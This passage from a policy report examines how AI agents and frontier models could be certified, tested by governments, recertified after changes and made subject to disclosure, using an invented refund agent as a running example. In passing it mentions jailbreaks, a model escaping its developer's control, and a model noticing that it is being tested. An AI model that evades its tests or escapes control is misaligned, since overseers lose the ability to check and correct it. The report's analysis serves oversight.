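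AISI could do little about either refusal. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would probably have overcome Anthropic's own decision in early September, but it would work less well against a refusal by the White House. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might release its model in Britain later, or not at all.

### The shutdown of June 2026

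On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a letter from five Democratic senators published by Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It forced Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone within hours, because the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

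The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. According to the senators, the concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

If the refund agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that day through no fault of its vendor. The shop would have needed a second model or enough staff to answer the emails. A certifier could prepare for this by testing the agent with a backup model and listing both models on the certificate.

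The senators accepted that the department might have had a real security concern, but they complained that nobody outside the department could tell what standard it had applied, which officials had decided, or how a company could appeal. They also worried that customers would move to Chinese models whose availability seemed more predictable. One Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown.

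### Bills to compel access

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bills that would make pre-release testing compulsory. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, analyses the first, the Secure AI Act of July 2026. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, handing over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. A developer that refused could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

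The NSA could then only offer guidance, and the developer could release the model whatever the tests found. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the NSA hasn't finished after 21 days. The bill would mainly ensure that the government knows about a danger before the public is exposed to it.

Warner's second bill would go further by creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

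On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual votes but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws.

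Other members of Congress want public testing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of it and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *S. 2938*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, has released a framework that gives the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna has called for certifying new models and creating a federal agency, Semafor reported.

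### Who has to go to court

Cruz is also negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

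Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would instead put the burden of proof on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

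The word "imminent" could exclude many serious risks. Suppose CAISI estimates from its tests that a model has a 10% chance of causing a $5 billion cyberattack within a year. The expected loss is $500 million, but a judge might well decide that the harm is not imminent. The model would then stay on sale until the danger became more obvious, when it might be too late to prevent the attack.

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it makes blocking a model much harder. He also objected that evaluators would register with the government but not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

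The draft is also more cautious than Anthropic's proposal from four months earlier. In June, the company asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). It also wanted fines tied to a company's global revenue, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Still, the June shutdown is a good argument for involving a court. A judge would have asked the Commerce Department what the danger was and whether a narrow jailbreak justified switching off two models worldwide. But a court case takes time, and a model that is breaking into other companies' systems can do great damage in a week. A reasonable compromise would let the agency suspend a model immediately, even on incomplete evidence, for a short fixed period such as ten days. To suspend it for longer, the agency would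 have to defend its reasons in court and get the court's approval.

### China and South Korea

China comes closest to requiring government approval. Under its generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, a service offered to the public that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Registration is formally called "filing", but in practice the regulator must accept it before the provider can launch the service. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

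A 2024 technical document required providers to prepare at least 2,000 questions for testing their models, covering political content, discrimination, privacy and other risks. Assessors then drew at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

These tests measure what a model writes, not what an agent does. A 90% pass rate would be far too low for an agent that handles refunds, since it could get 2,000 of 20,000 monthly requests wrong. But China does distinguish between a model and the products built on it. Local offices run a simpler registration for applications that use an already registered model, and had listed 105 such applications by the end of 2024.

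South Korea mostly encourages certification. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" uses such as medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. Under the Act, companies offering such systems should try to get them verified or certified in advance, but they don't need a certificate to sell them. Public bodies must give priority to certified products when they buy. This creates demand for certification, much as large retailers do for AIUC-1, but vendors with no public customers can ignore the preference.

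### Secrets and accountability

A public certifier has access to state secrets, an advantage that private firms can't easily match. A good test of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge. The NSA also knows about attacks on computer networks that it can't describe to a private auditor. The government therefore has to do at least part of the testing for these dangers itself.

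Secrecy makes the results less useful to everyone else. A vendor that fails a classified test may not learn enough to fix the problem, and a shop can't judge a certificate if it isn't allowed to read the criteria. The Secure AI Act would also create another copy of each model's weights that spies could steal. A public certifier could limit the harm from secrecy by publishing its rules, the list of models it has tested and the general reasons for each decision, and keeping only the test questions secret.

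Supporters of public control also argue that a government answers to voters and courts, while a company answers to its shareholders. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argue that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". This is a strong argument for letting the government set the standards. But a public agency isn't automatically accountable. The administration kept its review framework from both Congress and the public, and the senators had to write to it to ask what powers it was using.

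Political pressure could also distort a public certifier's decisions. An administration could use its approval power to punish a developer it is in a dispute with, or approve a friendlier company's model without proper scrutiny. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that a court struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Private certifiers face pressure too, but a vendor can switch certifiers more easily than it can leave its government's jurisdiction. Published criteria and a quick appeals process are therefore even more important for a public certifier than for a private one.

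### Staff and delay

The government may also struggle to hire enough people. Defense One reported that the US Tech Force, a programme that Trump's order relies on for cyber hiring, had taken on just ten employees by late May 2026, about five months after its launch. CAISI recruits separately, but AI companies can usually pay much more than an agency for the same skills.

The number of testers an agency needs depends mostly on what it tests. As an invented example, suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and testing each one takes ten people six weeks. If each person works 45 weeks a year, the agency needs 40 testers. If vendors instead submit 10,000 business agents a year, and each takes two people two weeks, the agency needs almost 900 testers, not counting any retesting when agents change.

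Delay is also a bigger problem for business agents than for frontier models. If the vendor updates the refund agent every week and each version has to wait 45 days, six newer versions will be waiting by the time the first is released. Some of those updates will fix security flaws, so a rule meant to protect customers would keep a vulnerable agent in use for an extra six weeks. A developer that spends months on a frontier model can plan for the wait more easily, but it too should be able to release urgent fixes at once.

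Even with more staff, a public tester could miss an attack or fail to notice that a model has detected the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology also points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that experts disagree about the key risks. The advantages of direct government testing are therefore greatest for a few very capable models, where the tests need secret knowledge and a failure could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

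### A public registry for agents

Almost all of these bodies and bills deal with models. One exception is Sen. Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, part of the package described in his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). It would require consumer-facing agents, such as one that shops on a person's behalf, to act in their users' best interests, protect sensitive data, and meet privacy and cybersecurity standards. NIST would write technical standards, and the FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents, which would get secure access to major online platforms.

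The bill probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent, because that agent works for the shop. But it might cover a customer's agent that writes to the shop to ask for a refund. The shop could look that agent up before dealing with it.

The registry could work like a public certificate, because vendors would value access to large platforms. Its reliability would depend on how agents were checked. If the FTC accepted vendors' own statements, the registry could attract untrustworthy agents, as TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites. To avoid testing thousands of agents itself, the FTC could require a report from an approved private laboratory and repeat a random sample of the tests.

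### International certification

A developer can sell the same model in dozens of countries, and few of those countries could afford to test it thoroughly. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has called for a standards body and certification for AI. In 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world might one day need an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

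The IAEA's inspectors get access because governments have signed treaties that require it. If they find a violation, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor. An AI agency built the same way could inspect and report, but would leave blocking or recalling AI agents to national governments. It would still be useful, since a small country could rely on its findings. But AI models would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because a developer can copy a model in minutes and run it somewhere else.

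AI companies have also proposed a national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to King & Spalding. FINRA, which is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal regulator, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. An AI version could pay industry salaries and act faster than a government agency, but it would be funded by the companies it oversees.

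Countries can also keep their own certifiers and accept one another's work, which is called mutual recognition. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, laboratories on each side can check radio equipment against the other side's rules. Manufacturers avoid a second round of testing abroad, and each side keeps its own requirements. The agreement's chapter on electrical safety never worked in practice, and OSHA still doesn't accept the CE mark.

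Governments can also choose to recognise foreign certificates only up to a certain level of risk. About 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria arrangement for computer security. Since 2014, members have generally had to accept each other's certificates only for the less demanding levels of testing, unless they have agreed on detailed common requirements for a type of product. They may also refuse a certificate on national security grounds. Governments could similarly recognise foreign certificates for refund agents but test frontier models themselves.

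Aviation shows why a country should keep the right to check products that another country has approved. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Europe's regulator then reviewed the plane itself and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

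A worldwide agreement on frontier models looks unlikely soon. According to Faegre Drinker's briefing, the United States has secured a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation. But Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain is preparing to call for international rules. The dispute over AISI's access also suggests that the US government sees early access to American models as a national asset, even when the other tester is a close ally.

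Recognizing foreign certificates would be easier for narrow agents because they involve fewer secrets. If the refund agent's vendor had a British certificate and wanted to sell in South Korea, a Korean certifier could accept the British tests of the payment limit, since the same code enforces it in both countries. The certifier would still have to repeat the customer email tests in Korean and check the agent's replies against Korean consumer law.

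## When a change to the agent voids its certificate

A certifier tests the refund agent at one moment. After that, the vendor may update it every week, the shop can change its permissions in minutes, and customers keep finding new ways to use it. A certificate therefore needs rules for which changes void it.

### What can change

| What changes | Who changes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The model's developer and the vendor | The developer retires the old model, so the vendor moves the agent to a new one |
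| Instructions | The vendor or the shop | The shop tells the agent to sound warmer |
| Tools | The vendor | The agent can now book a courier |
| Permissions | The shop | The refund limit goes up |
| Memory | The agent, as it works | The agent saves a note that staff once approved a late refund, then approves others |
| Other agents | Customers and other companies | Shopping agents start writing to the shop on customers' behalf |
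| Use | Customers | After Christmas, many emails concern gift cards |

A certifier that deals only with the vendor will hear about only some of these changes, because the agent's memory, the agents it meets and the requests it gets can all change without a new release. Mirto and colleagues see a basic mismatch between agents and ordinary software testing, which treats correctness as something a developer establishes before release. An agent's behaviour can drift with its memory, its updates and the work around it, so they argue that developers need to keep refreshing the evidence after release.

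A one-time certificate can become unreliable quickly. Suppose five of the items in the table each change once a month, and each change has a 5% chance of invalidating something the certificate relies on. The chance that everything still holds is 77% after one month, 46% after three months and less than 5% after a year. Freezing the agent would avoid this, but model developers retire old versions, and a frozen agent would not get security fixes.

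### Substantial modification in EU and American texts

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's duties.

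If the recruitment agent's vendor makes an unplanned switch to a different model, it can't tell whether the new model affects compliance until it has tested the agent. In practice, then, the rule requires some testing after every major change. The vendor decides for itself whether the change is substantial. If a notified body issued the certificate, the vendor must tell that body about relevant changes in advance. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

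The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines the same term differently. In the draft, the term covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The draft's examples are releasing the model's weights, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and adding a feature.

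This definition is nearly circular, because a developer must already suspect that a change is dangerous to know that it must assess the danger. The developer would describe in its own safety framework how it decides which changes count, although the Commerce Secretary could set criteria.

A substantial modification would require the developer to publish a new report on the model, and the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could order an extra audit, but the previous audit would not automatically become void. If the independent verification organisation concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to state in its report whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe and what the developer should do. The developer would have 21 days to tell the organisation what it had done in response.

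Neither text covers the refund agent, which is neither a high-risk system nor a frontier model. The certifier would have to write its own rules, and American medical regulation offers a more detailed example to follow.

### The FDA's change control plans

Makers of medical AI often want to retrain their models on new data, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median review took 162 days for devices authorised in 2024. A vendor that updates its agent every week would produce 23 new versions in that time.

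Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves specific future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps them:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the specifications that the changed device must meet. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
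2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If the device fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not make the change.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

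A manufacturer that follows the plan records the change and releases it without a new application. Minor changes that would never have needed an application also only have to be recorded. Any other significant change needs a new application, and a change to the plan itself generally does too. Departing from the plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court order.

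The guidance gives the invented example of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The plan allows the manufacturer to add phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Adding a heat-sensing camera would require a new application, as would offering the software to patients instead of doctors. In another example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but tests it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. This also requires a new application, which makes sense because an easier test could hide a decline in performance.

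Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, shows how a real plan has worked. Version 1 used only the scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that version 2 was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. Version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. Version 2 met the plan's requirement, although the differences were too small to show that it was better.

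Staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, co-wrote the study. The 10-point margin is also wide, since a fall of that size would mean missing almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 caught. Margins are even riskier when a company compares each version only with the one before. If the margin let each weekly update raise the refund agent's error rate by a tenth, the rate could be twelve times the original after six months. To address this, the FDA guidance recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version.

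Almarie and colleagues found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. They suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to use the plans, and the FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December of that year. The FDA has also drafted a policy that would extend this approach to medical devices in general.

A plan preserves only what the original tests measured. The FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, but only 3 had been tested on whether patients did better, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. An update can therefore pass every test in its plan without showing whether patients do better.

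| Rule | What requires a new assessment | Planned changes | Who decides first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Exempt for systems that keep learning, if the original documents describe the changes | Usually the provider |
| Draft Great American AI Act | No automatic reassessment by an auditor, but the director may order an audit after a substantial modification | No exemption | The developer |
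| FDA plan | A significant change outside the plan | Exempt if the manufacturer follows the plan | The manufacturer, using a list and tests that the FDA has approved |

Under each rule, the company that wants to release the change is the first to decide whether it is minor, and it has a reason to say that it is. The FDA's approach gives the company the least discretion because the agency approves the list of changes and the pass marks in advance. The refund agent's certifier could do the same.

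### A decision table for the refund agent

A change plan for the refund agent could provide for three responses. The first is notice, in which the vendor tells the certifier about the change and the certifier updates the version on the certificate. The second is a targeted retest, in which the certifier repeats only the tests that the change could affect. The third is full recertification, in which the certifier reviews the whole safety case again.

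| Change | Response | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded instructions | Notice, if the agent passes a standard set of automated tests | New wording can change behaviour, but the payment software still enforces the limits |
| New model version | Targeted retest with ordinary requests and attacks | The agent may make different mistakes, but the payment code is the same |
| Read-only access to the delivery database | Targeted retest for leaks and planted instructions | The agent could reveal an address or follow instructions hidden in a delivery note |
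| Permission to edit the customer database | Full recertification | An impostor could combine account edits with refunds |
| Refund limit raised from 200 to 2,000 dollars | Full recertification | The agent makes decisions that staff used to make, and each mistake can cost ten times as much |

Raising the limit undermines most of the safety case, even though it changes only one number. The agent used to pass refunds above 200 dollars to staff, so the original tests don't show how well it decides them. If it still makes up to 20 wrong refunds a month, the possible monthly loss rises from 4,000 to 40,000 dollars. A fraudster who tricks the agent could also gain more. The shop's daily cap of 10,000 dollars would still limit the loss, but five refunds at the new limit would use it up, so the shop would probably want to raise the cap too.

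The vendor could avoid some of this work by having the agent certified with a 2,000-dollar limit from the start. A shop could then choose a lower limit and would only need to notify the certifier.

A new model version needs extensive retesting. Lee and colleagues found that the same scaffolding can make one model harder to attack and another easier, so the certifier can't assume that results for one model apply to the next. The certifier can still reuse its review of the payment software and the company's procedures.

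Even a harmless-looking new instruction, such as "be generous with unhappy customers", could lead the agent to approve refunds that the policy rules out. Automated tests can check for this cheaply. If a simulated conversation costs 10 cents, 3,000 of them cost 300 dollars. The certifier should keep the test conversations secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise, a vendor could adjust the wording of its instructions until the agent passed, and would learn little about how the agent handles new requests.

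Small changes can add up to a large one, so the plan could require a full set of tests after every ten notices or every three months, whichever comes first. These tests would also catch some changes that nobody reports, such as those in the agent's memory.

### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

A certificate expires on a set date even if nothing has gone wrong. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for a system on the Annex III list of high-risk uses and up to five years for AI in regulated products. That is a long time for an agent that changes every week. AIUC-1's quarterly tests and yearly audit suit agents better, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its software.

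Suspension is temporary and can apply to just part of the certificate's scope. The certifier could suspend the refund agent's certificate if the vendor hid a change, missed a retest or let the error rate rise too far. The certifier should set the error threshold in advance. Thirty wrong refunds in a month would be reasonable, because the original tests allowed for up to 20 a month, and an agent that averaged exactly 20 would make 30 or more in only about 2% of months.

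Withdrawal cancels the certificate and is appropriate when a vendor deceived the certifier or failed to fix a serious problem by the deadline. The AI Act requires notified bodies to act proportionately, lets them give the provider time to correct the problem, and gives the provider a right of appeal. A private certifier should also offer an appeal, but during an active attack it should suspend the certificate before hearing the appeal.

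The shop may be depending on the agent when it loses its certificate. If the law required a certificate, the shop might have to switch the agent off at once. Under a voluntary scheme, the shop could keep using the agent, but its insurer might refuse to cover the losses.

Partial suspension can make this much less disruptive. For example, the certifier could suspend only the agent's permission to pay refunds without approval. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 requests a month and one in ten leads to a refund. If a clerk needs a minute to approve each refund, the shop could keep the agent for everything else with about 33 hours of extra work a month. Replacing the agent entirely would take about ten full-time clerks, assuming each can answer 12 requests an hour.

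The vendor could also return to the last certified version, and the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance whether they have a plan for this. Going back works only if an update caused the problem and the model's developer still offers the previous model. The certifier should therefore ask for a tested fallback before it issues the certificate. Otherwise it may hesitate to suspend an agent that thousands of shops rely on.

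### Would recertification discourage security fixes?

If every change required a long and expensive assessment, vendors would put off fixing security flaws. Suppose a fraudster is stealing the daily maximum of 10,000 dollars from the shop. Waiting a week for a retest could cost 70,000 dollars. A hurried fix that doubled the agent's ordinary mistakes for that week would add only about 900 dollars in losses, based on the safety case's limit of 4,000 dollars a month.

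The certifier should therefore let the vendor release an urgent fix immediately, provided the vendor reports it within a day and has it tested within a week. The FDA already makes some allowance for security fixes. Under its 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer generally doesn't need a new application for a change that strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device.

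A vendor might abuse this exception by calling a new feature a security fix, so the exception should exclude any change that gives the agent a new tool, more data or a higher spending limit. A fix that just removes a permission or tightens a software limit could require only notice and a quick check that the agent still works.

A vendor that pays for each retest has a reason to delay fixes or combine them into fewer releases. An annual fee that includes a reasonable number of retests would remove most of this incentive. The certificate could also set a deadline for fixing known flaws, and a vendor that missed it would risk suspension.

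## What should be disclosed, to whom and when

A shop that uses an AI agent can act on a suspended certificate or a risky new model version only if someone tells the shop about it. Disclosure can cover an agent's capabilities, limits, changes and failures, from before its release until its retirement. Most developers now publish far more about what their agents can do than about how safe the agents are.

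### What agent developers publish now

The best evidence on what developers disclose comes from the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents on the market. Its first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers gave ample information about capabilities but little about safety.

The latest edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls without help, and be able to change things outside the chat window. It also had to be a general-purpose product that anyone could use without programming, and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

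Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and safety tests. They used only public documents and demos, and a second person reviewed every entry. Companies had four weeks to send corrections but gave substantive comments on only four agents.

| What the researchers looked for | Agents that had it, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| A way to report security flaws, or rewards for finding them | 18 |
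| A general safety framework | 15 |
| Results of capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a system's abilities, risks, safeguards and test results. Most cards cover a model, and only four cover agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. ChatGPT Agent's card, for example, covers jailbreaks, invented facts, fairness and cyber capabilities.

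The disclosure gap is widest for products that businesses buy. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety fields for enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but publishes neither the method nor the results. A shop can't tell from this whether the testers tried anything like refund fraud.

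University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls basic safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". Some developers may have published more since, and the index leaves out specialised products like the refund agent. It also can't show unpublished tests, but those don't help a buyer who has only public documents.

### From before release to retirement

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that lists the evidence to expect in each of six phases, from specification to monitoring. They have not tested it, and it does not cover retirement. The table below covers the agent's whole lifecycle and shows what should be disclosed to whom.

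| Stage | Public | Deployer | Certifier | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Nothing yet | Planned scope, known limits and subcontractors | Safety case, code and all test results, including failures | Risk assessments for the most capable models |
| At release | A one-page record | The record, set-up instructions and what to monitor | The final version and any late changes | The record, and the full file on request |
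| At each change | New version number, date and a line on what changed | Advance notice of a new model, tool or limit | Every change, with its test results | Changes that could cause serious harm |
| In operation | Certificate status and error rate | Flaws that require action | Logs, complaints and error counts | Incident reports |
| At retirement | The end date | Notice, the last date for security fixes and how to close accounts | Final logs | Records it needs for an open investigation |

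Before release, the certifier needs almost everything, while the public needs very little because the agent may still change. The shop should see the planned scope before it signs a contract. It should also learn which subcontractors will handle its customers' data, since the vendor may rent the model from one company and run the agent on another's servers.

At release, the vendor should publish what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do and what it does badly. Test results should come with the names of whoever ran the tests and whoever paid for them. The shop also needs to know which limits the software enforces.

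A vendor that updates its agent weekly will add 52 entries to its change log each year. Few shops will read them all, so the vendor should send a separate message when it changes the model, a tool or a limit. The certifier needs the whole log to decide which changes require a new assessment.

Once the agent is operating, the shop holds the records of wrong refunds and complaints. The contract should therefore require the shop to send error counts to the vendor and the certifier, which can combine them with counts from other shops.

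If the shop retires the agent but leaves its access to the payment account open, an attacker could still use that access. The vendor should announce the end date, say, 90 days in advance, and tell the shop which passwords to cancel and what will happen to the agent's memory. The vendor should also keep the logs for a few years in case a customer disputes a refund.

### What the law requires so far

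California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its disclosure rules are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with these items:

- its website and a way to contact it
- the release date
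- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses and any general restrictions

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this is enough. Developers of this size must also publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. They report privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. This matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

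New York's law is nearly identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement naming their owners and contacts. The state opened its registration portal in November. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

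Section 111 of the draft Great American AI Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require nearly the same report. It would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, all of which would have to publish their catastrophic-risk assessments. California and New York require only the largest developers to publish theirs.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees | What only the authorities see |
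| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | In force | Safety framework and transparency reports | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same, plus named contacts |
| Section 111 | Discussion draft | Safety framework and transparency reports | Reports on risks from internal use, with no fixed schedule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | An entry in a public database | Technical documentation, on request |

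The European rules go into more detail because they cover finished products. Before selling the recruitment agent, the vendor must write technical documentation and then keep it for ten years. The documentation describes the agent's purpose, version, design and known limits, as well as the changes the vendor makes over the agent's life, and includes the signed and dated test reports. The employer gets instructions for use, and the public can look up the agent's purpose, a short description of how it works and whether it is still on the market.

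According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the recent delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The article on registration is in section 5, so the amendment did not formally postpone it. But section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, so vendors will probably have little to register before December 2027.

The Commission had also proposed that vendors who exempt themselves from the high-risk rules no longer have to register. The European Parliament and the member states refused, though these vendors get a simpler registration procedure (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Registration is a useful check because it lets outsiders see who has claimed the exemption.

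The disclosures these laws require would not show the shop how often its refund agent pays the wrong person. The American laws concern models and catastrophic risks, and require public reports mainly at release and after major changes. They have no rules for retirement, whereas the EU database at least shows that a product has left the market. The shop would therefore have to get the rest through its contract or from a private certificate.

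### A one-page record for the refund agent

The record below is invented. It assumes that the agent got its certificate in September 2026 and moved to a new model in November.

| Item | Entry on 1 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 4.4 |
| Model | Model A, November 2026 version; Model B is the tested backup |
| Subcontractors | The model's developer, a cloud host and a payment processor; all three handle customer data |
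| Permitted scope | Answers email in English, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $200 |
| Limits in software | $200 per refund, $10,000 per day, and a three-day hold after a change of address |
| Limits that depend on the model | Checking identity, following the refund policy and making no false promises |
| Outside the scope | Gift-card orders, other languages and account edits |
| Ordinary tests | The certifier found no wrong payment in 3,000 independent tests, so the rate for similar requests is probably below 1 in 1,000 |
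| Attack tests | Two testers who had read the agent's instructions tried for ten days and obtained no money |
| Failed attempts | Version 4.1 made four wrong payments in 3,000 tests |
| Known limits | Sometimes promises delivery dates it can't know; is slow to pass angry customers to staff |
| The certifier's access | Code, logs and failed tests, but not the model's training records |
| Who paid | The vendor paid a fixed fee, which is 2% of the certifier's income |
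| Changes since September | 14 October: reworded replies (notice). 9 November: new model (retested and passed) |
| Results in use | Seven wrong refunds in 60,000 requests, as counted by the shop |
| Incidents | None reported |
| Information withheld | The agent's instructions (trade secret) and details of the attacks (security); the certifier has read both |
| Status and contact | Valid until 31 August 2027; the vendor's safety officer answers questions |

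The entry on limits that depend on the model may be the most useful to the shop, because it shows where staff need to check the agent's work. An insurer would probably look first at the daily cap and the results in use.

Every line needs an entry, even if it is "none" or "not tested". Staufer and colleagues had to distinguish between agents that definitely lacked a safeguard and agents for which they couldn't find any information, and a blank line would leave the shop with the same problem.

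The line on failed attempts could discourage testing, since a vendor that tests more will find more failures to list. Giving the number of tests next to the number of failures reduces this problem. A reader who knows that 20 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% will think four failures in 3,000 tests look better than none in 20.

### Trade secrets and help to attackers

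Vendors can reasonably object that competitors would read the record too. But most of it is test results, which don't show how to build the agent, and the agent's instructions and code can stay with the certifier. Competitors may quote the list of known limits in their advertising, but that list is what a buyer most needs to know. A law or scheme that required the list from every vendor would at least treat them all alike.

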